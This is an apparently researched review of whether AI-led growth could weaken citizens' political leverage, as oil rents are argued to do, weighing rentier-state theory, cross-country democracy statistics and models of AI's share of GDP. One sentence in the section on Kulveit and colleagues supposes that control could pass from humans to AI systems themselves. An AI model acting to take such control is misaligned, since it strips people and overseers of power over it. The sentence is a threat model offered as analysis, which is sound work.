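# AI-led growth, economic concentration and the political leverage of workers

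## The argument and the terms it uses

Several economists, legal scholars and writers on artificial intelligence argue that ordinary people could lose political power if AI comes to produce most of a country's wealth. Governments and firms would need fewer workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they would have less reason to grant votes, good wages or public services. Many of them compare this future to oil-rich states, whose governments rely on oil revenue and tend to be less democratic than those of other countries with similar incomes.

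Stephen Holmes (2026), a law professor at New York University, gives the plainest version of the argument in *The AI curse*. Citizens can put pressure on the powerful by refusing to work, pay tax, send their sons to war or give their votes, and each refusal "presupposes someone who needs what you can withhold." Holmes finds this pattern throughout modern history. States that wanted mass armies had to seek some consent from the men they recruited. Industrial cities built sewers for the poor because disease reached the rich as well. Henry Ford paid five dollars a day because mass production needed customers with money. In Holmes's account, workers, women, soldiers and dissidents still had to fight for their rights, but their victories lasted because the powerful needed them.

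Political leverage is the ability of workers or citizens to win concessions because they can withhold something that rulers or owners need. Train drivers have it when a strike would stop people in a city from getting to work and nobody could replace the drivers quickly.

Holmes lists votes alongside labour and taxes, but while employers need workers to produce anything, politicians need votes because a constitution requires them and enough people would resist anyone who ignored it. People would still have the formal right to vote in an economy that needed no workers, so the argument must also explain why elections would lose their force. Holmes argues that when rulers can deny rights without losing anything, those rights become favours that the rulers can take back. This is a prediction about how rulers behave, and writers most often support it with evidence from oil states.

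### Rents and rentier states

The comparison with oil depends on rent in the economic sense, which is income above what would keep a resource or business in use. It usually arises because supply is limited or competition is weak. Suppose an oil field costs $15 a barrel to run, including a normal return for whoever drilled it, and the world price is $70. The owner would keep pumping at $15, so the other $55 is rent.

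The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, traces the idea of rent to Adam Smith, who observed that wages and profits help to determine a price while rent results from it. The owner in the example collects $55 because oil sells for $70. Beblawi repeats the economist Alfred Marshall's warning that rent almost never occurs in a pure form, because nearly all income includes some return on effort. An AI company's profits would likewise be partly a return on the chips and research it paid for and, if rivals could not catch up, partly rent.

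Rent does not have to come from natural resources. In the Gulf states that Beblawi describes, foreigners could practise many trades only under the name of a local sponsor, who took a share of the proceeds in return. Beblawi counts that share as rent, so the word can reasonably be used for income that comes from weak competition in software.

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents, typically from oil sold abroad, and little from taxing its people. The political scientist Michael Ross recounts in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that economists in the early twentieth century used the term for European states that lent money to foreign governments. In a 1970 study of Iran, Hussein Mahdavy gave it the current meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Egypt's income from ships passing through the Suez Canal is also a rent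 of this sort.

Beblawi narrowed the definition to four features: rents dominate the economy, they come from abroad, only a few people help to generate them while everyone else distributes or spends them, and the government is their main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s had all four. Oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue and at least 95% of exports, but only 2 to 3% of the labour force worked in producing and distributing it. These governments charged almost no tax and gave out jobs and free services. From the early 1950s, Kuwait also distributed money by buying land at prices that bore little relation to its market value. Beblawi thought that people who paid so little tax demanded much less of a say in politics. Giacomo Luciani, who edited the volume that first published Beblawi's chapter, drew a related distinction between productive states, which live on what their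 own economies produce, and allocative states, which mainly hand out income from elsewhere.

Beblawi insisted that the rent come from abroad because rent that residents pay to one another only moves money around, and somebody in the country must first produce something to pay with. A large internal rent therefore requires a productive class, while rent from abroad can support a country that produces little else. An AI company that sells mostly to domestic firms with human staff fits the definition badly for this reason. But Beblawi assumed that production requires people. If machines did most of the producing, domestic rent could have the effects that he expected only from foreign rent.

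Ross uses the same definition to explain why countries that export crops are not rentier states. Crops generally yield no rent, the export income goes into private hands, and farming employs many people. An AI industry could resemble oil in its large rents and small workforce, but it would be closer to farming in who receives the money, at least while private shareholders own it.

The political resource curse is the claim that oil and mineral wealth makes a country less democratic or keeps autocracies in place. Saudi Arabia is a standard example. Its oil money has paid for programmes that, on some accounts, reduced the pressure for democracy. Ross tested the claim statistically across 113 countries in a 2001 article.

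There is also an economic resource curse. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) traces the idea partly to a 1995 paper by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, who found that countries which depended more on resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. One common explanation is Dutch disease, in which resource exports push up a country's currency and wages until its other exporters can no longer compete. The argument about leverage does not depend on the economic curse, because a country can grow fast under rulers who ignore its citizens.

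### From oil to AI

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. Most of the rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work. A company with access to it could keep its accounts, write its software and answer its customers without hiring anyone, and with good enough robots it could run its warehouses too. Some writers use a less demanding definition. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), requires only that AI match any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which leaves out physical work.

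In *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes how the oil mechanism might apply to AI. A ruler hires foreign contractors to extract oil, sells it, and pays security forces with the proceeds. Most of the population contributes little to this, so the ruler gains little by educating or protecting them. Ng worries that AI could put many more people in that position if it did their work more cheaply and only a few people controlled it. He expects the danger to be greatest in countries that are already less democratic.

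Kulveit and colleagues published a much more general argument in January 2025. They hold that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. One is that people steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other, which is harder to see, is that these systems cannot run without human work and judgement, so whoever manages them has to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may be the stronger one.

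The argument also applies to governments, through taxes, security forces and the law. Police officers and soldiers come from the population they control and can refuse an order, which limits what a ruler can do to that population. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons would weaken this limit even in a country that had never had a rentier economy. Rentier states are therefore only one illustration of the argument. In its worst outcome, control could pass from all humans to the AI systems themselves, whereas even an oil monarchy is ruled by people.

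An obvious reply is that governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would protect people's purchasing power but make them depend on the government, giving it economic leverage over them. The point is a good one, but it identifies a risk and doesn't show that voters couldn't defend payments that nearly all of them relied on.

Carvalho, also writing in January 2025, describes a scenario that begins with market power. Governments want growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they give AI companies separate, more lenient laws. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, until an "AI black hole" has absorbed a large part of the world economy. Security agencies then draw the companies into partnerships with the state. Ownership ends up in very few hands, mainly in the United States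 and China, and a company could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI.

Carvalho's second mechanism is that investors, skilled people and workers stop depending on one another. Once production and military strength no longer rise with population, elites have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Carvalho says that this mechanism, unlike market concentration, does not depend on how well the leading companies can keep competitors out. Cheap, competitive AI would therefore weaken only part of the argument. Carvalho presents the whole scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve study, and compares it most closely with the effects of colonialism on indigenous societies.

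The "intelligence curse" is the claim that AI able to replace labour removes the incentive for states and firms to invest in people. Luke Drago used the name in an essay in January 2025 and developed the idea with Rudolf Laine in a series of essays that April. They argue that a government builds schools, roads and honest courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and that a technology company offers high salaries because it cannot get skilled staff otherwise. If AI does the work, neither kind of spending pays for itself. Parents may still want human teachers, but that does not give a government a financial reason to pay for them.

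Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than the one oil produces, because oil runs out and people have to extract it, whereas AI could keep improving and take over the jobs of soldiers and officials as well. They accept that the incentive may not decide the outcome and that culture and institutions can resist it. Their argument is about investment in people, so what they predict could happen in a country that still held fair elections, at least for a while.

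Holmes's argument assumes the least about what AI can do. It requires only that AI make elites less dependent on everyone else, not that it make anyone useless. He thinks this has been happening for decades, as professional soldiers, contractors and drones replaced mass armies and automation made many workers less secure. People living on stipends could be well supplied with goods and still have little bargaining power. Reduced dependence is easier to accept as a premise than full automation, but Holmes does not say how far dependence has to fall before rights weaken. Without a threshold, almost any loss of democratic quality could seem to fit his argument. If partial declines are enough, though, the effects of past ones should already be visible.

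### Five links in the argument

Taken together, these accounts form a chain of five links. Each link can fail while the others hold.

1. AI concentrates output. The AI sector consists of the firms that train and sell AI models, together with the makers and owners of the chips and data centres they run on. For this link to hold, that sector must account for a large part of what a country produces. It fails if people go on spending most of their money on things that AI does little to provide.
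2. Income moves from labour to owners. AI must replace workers on a scale that pushes the labour share down. If it mostly makes workers more productive and employers still compete to hire them, wages can keep up.
3. Firms or the state collect the income as rent. Strong competition would break this link, even with few workers left, because customers would receive the gains as lower prices.
4. Rulers then depend less on taxes, work and military service. They may not, if the rent stays with shareholders whom the government cannot easily tax, or if citizens control something else that the industry needs, such as permission to build data centres.
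5. Institutions fail to compensate. Elections, courts, unions or public ownership might preserve what people lose as workers. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, is the usual example.

An argument with five steps is less likely to hold than it seems when read as a story. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 33% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and they would understate the danger if some steps turned out to be unnecessary. For example, a government with good enough drones and surveillance software could stop needing soldiers while wages were still high and many companies were competing to sell it the software.

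## Whether oil and minerals make countries less democratic

The comparison between AI and oil is only useful if oil weakens democracy. Political scientists have argued about this for more than twenty years, and most of them use the same kind of data, which records how much oil each country had in each year and how democratic it was. Researchers can't assign oil fields to countries at random, so they mostly disagree about which countries and years to compare.

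### Comparing countries with one another

In his 2001 article, Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil by dividing a country's fuel exports by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. He scored democracy from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). He estimated whether countries that relied more on oil were less democratic five years later than countries that relied on it less but had similar incomes, Muslim shares of the population and starting democracy scores. He also accounted for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

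Each extra percentage point of GDP in oil exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. Oil exports vary widely between countries, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and an increase of that size was associated with a fall of 0.49 points. Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait exported oil worth roughly 45% of GDP in the mid-1990s, and on Ross's estimate this lowered each country's score by about 1.5 points. A country equally dependent on ores and metals would score 2.1 points lower.

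Exports of food and other crops showed no such harm. The estimates for both were slightly positive, though only the one for food was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. This fits Ross's view that crop exporters are not rentier states, but his test can't separate the effects of low rents, private ownership and a large workforce. Of these features, an AI industry might share only private ownership. Metals partly test the role of the workforce, because mining, like oil production, needs few workers. If a small workforce were enough to weaken democracy, metals should do about as much damage as oil. Ross's 2001 results suggested that they did. In his later review of the field, however, he concludes that petroleum is the only resource researchers have consistently linked to less democracy, although few have looked closely at other minerals.

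Ross also estimated that oil does more harm to democracy in poor countries. He imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year, all of it for export. If income was $800 a head beforehand, the country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points over five years. At $1,720, the average in his data, it would fall by 0.54 points, and at $8,000 by only 0.16.

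Ross explains that this difference comes from the arithmetic of his equation. Twenty million people with $800 each make a $16 billion economy, so the new field would supply nearly 40% of the country's output, counting the new oil. At $8,000 a head it would supply about 6%. If the richer country's field were ten times as large, producing $100 billion a year, the equation would predict the same loss of 0.93 points. Ross's figures therefore show that oil matters less when it is a small part of the economy, but not that wealth protects a country where oil is a large part. On this estimate, high incomes would not protect the United States if AI came to produce a third of its output.

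### Comparing countries with their own past

Countries with oil may also differ from countries without it in ways that nobody has measured. One remedy is to add country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline. The analysis then compares Kuwait in years when it relied heavily on oil with Kuwait in years when it relied on it less heavily, rather than with Denmark. Anything about Kuwait that never changes, such as its geography or colonial past, drops out of the comparison.

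In a footnote, Ross reports that oil and minerals were no longer statistically significant when he did this. Only income and the earlier democracy score remained significant.

This is a serious weakness in the 2001 result, but it does not prove that oil is harmless. If a country has had both oil and a king for as long as records exist, and the oil keeps the king in power, the country's democracy score never changes, so a comparison over time cannot detect the effect. Of the 166 countries in *The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, 58 were autocracies throughout the period studied and 25 were democracies throughout. Their kind of model predicts whether a country is a democracy or not, and adding fixed effects to it would have dropped all of these countries, which make up half the sample.

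Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, traced oil producers back to the years before they found oil, in some cases to the early nineteenth century, because countries have more time to change over a longer record. They objected that the usual method assumes Venezuela would have turned out like Denmark without oil. They thought Colombia was a fairer comparison, because the two had been a single country until 1830 and were both poor and authoritarian when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917. If the two later developed along similar lines, oil can't have made much difference. They concluded that dependence on oil or minerals had no general effect on democracy in either direction.

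Haber and Menaldo published a larger version of their study in 2011, with data from 1800 to 2006. It persuaded many people that the theory of a political resource curse, in which income from oil and minerals makes countries less democratic, was wrong. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) summarizes the study's results before disputing them. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries that Haber and Menaldo examined, eight tended to become less democratic when resource income rose, as the theory predicts. Another 19 tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a fixed-effects regression across 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

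Andersen and Ross (the same Michael Ross) reply that the country-by-country part of this work has no control group. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster towards democracy over the same years. Near the end of their article, Haber and Menaldo did compare oil states with their neighbours. Andersen and Ross also repeated that comparison, allowing the effect of oil to change after 1980. The effect became more negative in all four of their tests, and the change was statistically significant in three.

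### The change around 1980

Their other objection is that oil could not have affected many governments during most of the two centuries the data cover. Before 1918 no country produced oil worth even $100 per person, in 2007 prices. In 1949 only four did, and by 2006 there were 49.

When oil did become important, governments at first received little of the rent. Until the late 1960s, a handful of large Western companies controlled most production in the developing world, along with shipping and marketing, and kept most of the money. Then governments renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets, and seizures peaked between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

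Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own data to calculate how often countries became democracies before and after this change. The table gives the yearly rates in per cent, first with the threshold for counting as an oil producer set at $100 of oil per person and then at $500.

| Years | Below $100 a head | Above $100 a head | Below $500 a head | Above $500 a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
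| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Before 1980 oil made no noticeable difference to whether countries became democracies. Afterwards, countries with little or no oil became democracies more than twice as often as producers, and countries below the $500 line did so nearly five times as often as those above it. The gap opened because the rate rose among countries with little or no oil, as democracies replaced dictatorships across Latin America, eastern Europe and parts of Africa, while the rate for all producers together hardly changed.

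These rates do not account for other differences between the two groups, so Andersen and Ross also ran the test with fixed effects for each country and year. They again found a negative effect that appeared only around 1980, but its size depends heavily on the year chosen for the break. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil income, about $2,600 a head, went with a five-year fall of 1 point on a 100-point democracy scale if they placed the break in 1980, and 4.7 points if they placed it in 1984. The larger figure is close to Ross's original estimate of 0.49 on a 10-point scale. Even so, they calculate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in producers' democracy scores after 1984.

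Andersen and Ross think the nationalisations caused the change, but admit they cannot prove it. Oil prices also jumped in 1973–74 and 1978–79, so governments were taking a larger share of a much larger sum, and the effects of nationalisation and higher prices are hard to separate.

The oil industry needed few workers in 1960 as well as in 1985, so a small workforce alone does not seem to have been enough to hold back democracy. The harm appeared once governments received large sums from oil. If that is the reason, a privately owned AI industry would not have the same effect unless the state found a way to collect its profits. The parallel is loose, though, because before the 1970s oil was a smaller part of most economies and much of the rent went to shareholders in other countries. The owners of an American AI company would mostly be rich Americans who could spend their money on American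 politics, and oil in the developing world provides little evidence about such a case.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016) dispute that anything changed in 1980. They followed 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008, leaving out countries such as Norway that were full democracies from the start. They found no robust long-run effect of oil rents on an overall democracy score, civil liberties or political rights. When they repeated Andersen and Ross's main calculation using only the years after 1980, they found a positive effect of oil on democracy.

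But dropping the earlier years also changes the comparison. Each country is now compared with its own average since 1980, so the calculation can pick up only the effect of later rises and falls in oil income. A country that nationalised its oil in 1975 and then stayed equally autocratic for thirty years adds almost nothing to the estimate. For the overall democracy score, Blanco and colleagues also had to leave out nine countries whose scores never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Libya and the United Arab Emirates. If oil works by keeping regimes as they are, its effect should be strongest there. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying they know of no statistical method that uses the differences between countries and also removes everything unmeasured about them.

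Missing data may explain some of the disagreement. Autocracies publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually discard incomplete rows, which leaves them with too few autocracies. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (2017), Lall filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Like Andersen and Ross, he found that oil had a negative effect on democracy, but only after the nationalisations.

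Oil might also look harmful if bad government increased oil production. Ross argues in his review that bad government is more likely to reduce it, since investors avoid unstable and undemocratic countries. Rich democracies receive about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries do. If oil had no political effect, the most troubled countries should therefore have less recorded oil than others. This bias would make oil look better for democracy than it is.

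### The Middle East and other regions

Ahmadov's meta-analysis, *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013), combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that, overall, more oil went with less democracy. Ahmadov calls the association nontrivial, while Blanco and colleagues summarise the same result as small. The association was somewhat more negative in the Middle East and North Africa, but in Latin America more oil went with more democracy. Combining studies reduces the influence of any one odd result, but it does little to correct a problem that most of them share, and nearly all of them draw on the same few dozen oil states.

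Blanco and colleagues summarise the political scientist Thad Dunning's explanation for Latin America. In very unequal countries, the rich resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them. Oil gives the government another source of money, so the rich have less to fear from elections. This explanation would not carry over well to AI, because the rent from AI would belong largely to the rich and any redistribution would have to come from them.

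In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Smith and Waldner take the regional point much further. They note that since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democracies while those in the Middle East have remained firmly autocratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and Southeast Asian producers split between new democracies and durable dictatorships. Indonesia and Mexico, both oil-rich and long authoritarian, became democratic around 2000. Smith and Waldner conclude that if a political resource curse exists at all, it is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that researchers have mistaken the results of particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa for a general law about oil.

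Smith and Waldner add that the small Gulf principalities are a misleading sample because it includes only the states that survived. A sheikhdom absorbed by a larger neighbour would not appear in the data as a country. When they correct for this survivorship bias, they no longer find a curse. Elsewhere, they think oil may even have helped some new democracies become established.

Ross's 2001 article gives some support to them. When he added a separate effect for countries on the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60%, though it was still statistically significant. Middle Eastern countries scored 3.65 points lower on democracy whether or not they had oil, a far bigger difference than he found for oil itself.

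But most of the very oil-rich countries are on the Arabian Peninsula. In Ross's data, the correlation between being there and relying on oil was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two always went together. Leaving out the Gulf monarchies therefore removes the highest levels of oil wealth as well as a region with an unusual history. If oil holds back democracy only when a country has an enormous amount of it per person, the evidence would look much as Smith and Waldner describe. Too few countries in other regions have that much oil to settle the matter.

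### After oil production peaks

Studying a country as its oil runs down is a different kind of test, because its history and region stay the same while its oil income falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, found 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then declined for at least ten years. They compared each country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the general trend among these producers, from ten years before the peak to twenty years after.

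Before the peak, the scores followed the trend. Afterwards they began to rise, and fifteen years later they were about 9 percentage points above the trend. After ten years, 33 of the 36 countries had gained. The increase was about 13 points in the 22 countries that peaked after 1980, and about 8 points, which was not statistically significant, in those that peaked earlier. This difference fits the claim that oil mattered more once governments controlled it. Among countries that peaked after 1980, the larger producers gained about 20 points and the smaller ones about 14, but only six were larger producers, so the difference could easily be chance.

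The order of events is also roughly consistent with oil money having held democracy back. Government revenue started to fall a year after the peak and was lower by about 10% of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Governments did not respond with more violence, and after about a decade they used less.

This is better evidence than most earlier comparisons, because the exact year of a peak depends on geology and the state of hundreds of wells, so a government can hardly plan it. But Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries in which a coup, a war or another large event happened close to the peak. They report that the result holds when those countries are excluded. Their list of the largest gains includes Hungary, where the collapse of communism was surely a more important cause than oil.

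The result also looks less encouraging when oil producers are compared with countries that have no oil. Producers that peaked after 1980 had been falling steadily behind those countries in democracy before the peak. They stopped falling further behind afterwards, but oil producers were still much less democratic than other countries.

Unlike AI, oil fields decline without anybody deciding that they should. Protesters in these countries faced governments that were already losing money. If AI kept improving and its profits kept growing, citizens could not count on falling government revenue to help them.

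### Keeping autocracies in place or breaking democracies

Oil could lower average democracy scores either by helping existing autocracies survive or by turning democracies into autocracies. Haber and Menaldo pointed out in 2007 that these are separate hypotheses and need different comparisons. Researchers can test whether oil destroys democracy by comparing democracies before and after they found it. To test whether oil keeps autocracies going, they have to estimate whether a country would have become democratic without it.

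The evidence that oil helps autocracies survive is fairly strong, at least for the period since about 1980. Ross looked at 104 countries that were autocracies in 1960 or when they later became independent. By 2008, none with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico had successfully become a democracy. Other researchers have found that oil keeps individual autocrats in office longer. Oil does not guarantee their survival, however. The Shah of Iran had a great deal of oil money and still fell in 1979, though the government that replaced him was not a democracy either.

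Wiens and colleagues tested both possibilities in one model, using data from 1816 to 2006 and a yes-or-no measure of democracy. They let the effect of resources differ according to whether a country had been a democracy the year before. In autocracies, more dependence on resources meant a lower chance of becoming democratic, and the effect built up over time. If a country like Egypt, where resources made up about 5% of GDP, had a 5% chance of being a democracy, a permanent rise of a quarter in its resource dependence would reduce that chance to 3.4% after ten years. In a country like Saudi Arabia, a permanent rise from 35% to 38.5% of GDP would reduce the same 5% chance to about 2.3%.

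In democracies they found no appreciable effect. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) likewise found that resource windfalls left the political system of democracies unchanged. Blanco and colleagues describe a similar result by Kevin Tsui, who studied large oil discoveries. Countries that were undemocratic before a discovery ended up about 10 percentage points less democratic than similar countries without one. He found no difference in countries that were at least somewhat democratic. Tsui used a graded scale, so he should have noticed democracies that became less democratic without collapsing.

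Ross's review of the whole literature reports more mixed findings. Some researchers find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and a smaller group finds that it stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions but can undermine others. It is also unclear how much being a democracy in itself protects a country. According to the meta-analysis in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, a country's previous form of government seems to matter less than its wider economic and political institutions.

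The better-supported claim would apply to a country like China, where large AI revenues could help an authoritarian government last. But most writers who worry about AI and political leverage are at least as concerned about established democracies such as the United States, where people already have the rights they might lose. The second claim matters more for those countries, and most of the evidence from oil is against it or inconclusive.

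That is only partly reassuring. Wiens and colleagues' data contain just 72 changes from democracy to autocracy in almost two centuries. All the countries they class as highly dependent on resources were autocracies, and even Norway falls into their low-dependence group. They calculated that the effect would be negligible in a democracy where resources made up a quarter of GDP, but they had to extrapolate from democracies that depended on resources much less.

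## Whether AI would concentrate output in one sector

Oil seems to do the most political damage where it makes up a large part of the economy, as in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia, where oil and other resources have supplied roughly 35 to 45% of GDP. The AI sector would need a similar share to put a government in the same position. Sectors that improve quickly often end up as a smaller part of the economy, though many people expect AI's rapid improvement to give it a share that large.

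### Quantity and spending

A sector's share of GDP depends on the price of its output as well as the quantity. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that agriculture's share of GDP is falling towards zero, and that manufacturing is following the same path in many countries. Both have become far more productive. Food became cheap, but people did not want to eat much more of it, so they spent the savings on other things. Spending tends to shift towards sectors whose productivity grows slowly, because their relative prices rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

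AI could therefore produce most of a country's output, measured by quantity, without accounting for most of its spending. An AI company could answer a thousand times as many questions as it did the year before and collect less money for them. Governments tax that money, and owners spend it on lobbying or security guards, so the comparison with oil depends on AI's share of total spending.

The elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one good replaces another, determines which way the share moves. Suppose an economy produces only AI services and everything else, in amounts A and H. If the elasticity s is constant and the price of each good equals what one more unit is worth to buyers, then:

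spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else = k × (A/H)^((s − 1)/s)

The constant k reflects how much buyers value each good to begin with. The exponent combines the change in quantity with the change in price. If A doubles relative to H, people buy twice as much AI, but its relative price falls by a factor of 2^(1/s). When s is below 1, the price falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, so total spending on AI goes down.

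For example, suppose people spend $1 on AI for every $9 they spend on other things, so AI makes up 10% of the economy. Suppose AI output then grows 100-fold while the output of everything else stays the same.

| Elasticity (s) | Fall in AI's relative price | AI's share of spending afterwards | Size of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000-fold | 0.1% | 1.1 times as large |
| 1 | 100-fold | 10% | 1.6 times as large |
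| 2 | 10-fold | 53% | 3.6 times as large |

Depending on the elasticity, the same technical progress can make AI a negligible part of the economy or more than half of it. Even small differences around 1 matter. AI's share would fall to about 3% with an elasticity of 0.8 and rise to about 19% with 1.2. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI precisely enough to tell those two cases apart.

### The case for bottlenecks

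Aghion and colleagues add this effect to a model of AI that extends other economists' models of automation. They treat GDP as a combination of many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. Machines do the automated tasks, people do the rest, and the stock of machines grows while the number of workers does not. Automating more tasks raises the automated share of the economy, but the products of already automated tasks keep getting cheaper, which lowers that share.

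In one example from Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost every task, yet the automated part of the economy levels off at about a third of GDP. That share would fall if newly automated tasks didn't keep adding to it. Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough about automation to tell which of these two effects would be stronger in general.

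Charles Jones, one of the three, has since developed the idea with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They treat every task as a "weak link", so total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows, however well the others go. They then estimate the effect of making some tasks infinitely productive while everything else stays the same. Software is about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country about 2% richer, and at their preferred value of 0.3 the gain would be smaller. If AI did half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50% at 0.5, but would more than triple at 0.75.

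Their best evidence about shares comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computers' share of private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use vastly more computing than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, which is consistent with an elasticity below 1.

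The value of 0.3 is less certain. Jones and Tonetti base it on estimates of how easily machines in general replace workers in general, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates come from decades in which every machine needed people around it. A spreadsheet could not take over the accountant's other duties, so cheaper spreadsheets left the accountant as the bottleneck. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) makes the same point about computers that invert matrices quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. An AI system that could also make that decision would remove the bottleneck, and the old estimates would be poor evidence of how easily it could replace workers.

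### AI that can do whole jobs

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a single task, and the low elasticity of substitution applies only between tasks. If people must always do 5% of the tasks, infinitely good machines on the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve. But if machines can eventually do every task, human work no longer limits output, so growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital.

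The timing depends heavily on how fast automation proceeds. When they assume that automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In a May 2026 talk, Jones put the 2040 figure at 13%. One critic, Bayesian Investor, expects at least 30% by then in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), because automation would arrive sooner than Jones assumes. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to their different views on bottlenecks.

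This disagreement is partly about what AI will be able to do, which economic history can't settle. A system that drafts contracts makes a lawyer more productive, and clients still pay mainly for the lawyer, but one that can take a case from the first meeting to the verdict competes with the whole law firm. The elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else could therefore start below 1 and rise as AI learns to do more.

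*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tries to quantify the second possibility. The standard version of the simulation holds the rent from AI at about an eighth of output, which Wossnig regards as conservative. Once AI does whole jobs instead of assisting people inside ordinary firms, and its owners gain more power over prices, the rent rises to about a quarter of output, or almost half in the extreme case. Wossnig assumes this rise, so the figures show what would follow from a growing AI share but are not evidence that the share will grow.

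In Carvalho's scenario, AI companies buy up energy, logistics and other industries, so the Baumol effect would not prevent concentration. If AI made diagnosis almost free, patients would spend little on it and more on whatever remained scarce, perhaps hospital beds and nursing. An AI company that owned the hospitals would collect that money too. Carvalho expects AI to become an input to so many kinds of thinking that a few suppliers could control much of the world's cognitive labour, which would help them take over other industries. This concentration would come from takeovers, which competition authorities can block, and would not require customers to spend most of their income on AI itself.

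### Why oil exporters differ

The limit in the formula does not apply to an oil exporter, because foreigners buy most of its oil. A small producer can also pump more without moving the world price much. If oil makes up 10% of a country's economy and its output grows 100-fold at the same price, oil would then make up about 92% of the economy, whatever the country's own citizens wanted to buy. The limit applies only to the world as a whole, since the price would collapse if every exporter did this at once.

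AI can be exported too, since companies can serve customers anywhere through the internet. Wossnig models the AI rent as a licence fee that flows abroad from a country that hosts none of the leading companies. If the whole world paid an eighth of its income to AI companies in the United States, and the country went on producing about a quarter of everything else, AI would make up about 36% of the American economy, roughly the same share as natural resources in Saudi Arabia. A fairly modest share of world spending could therefore make one country's output about as concentrated as a petrostate's.

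So far the United States sells very little AI abroad. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, reports that exports of computer services ran at about $22 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, less than 0.1% of GDP. That category includes foreign subscriptions to AI models, but also unrelated work such as designing computer systems. It may miss sales that American companies make through foreign subsidiaries, though these would have to be enormous to make AI exports a large share of GDP. South Korea arguably resembles an oil exporter more than the United States does. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) reports that the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's supply of DRAM, a common kind of memory chip.

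### A separate sector or an input to every sector

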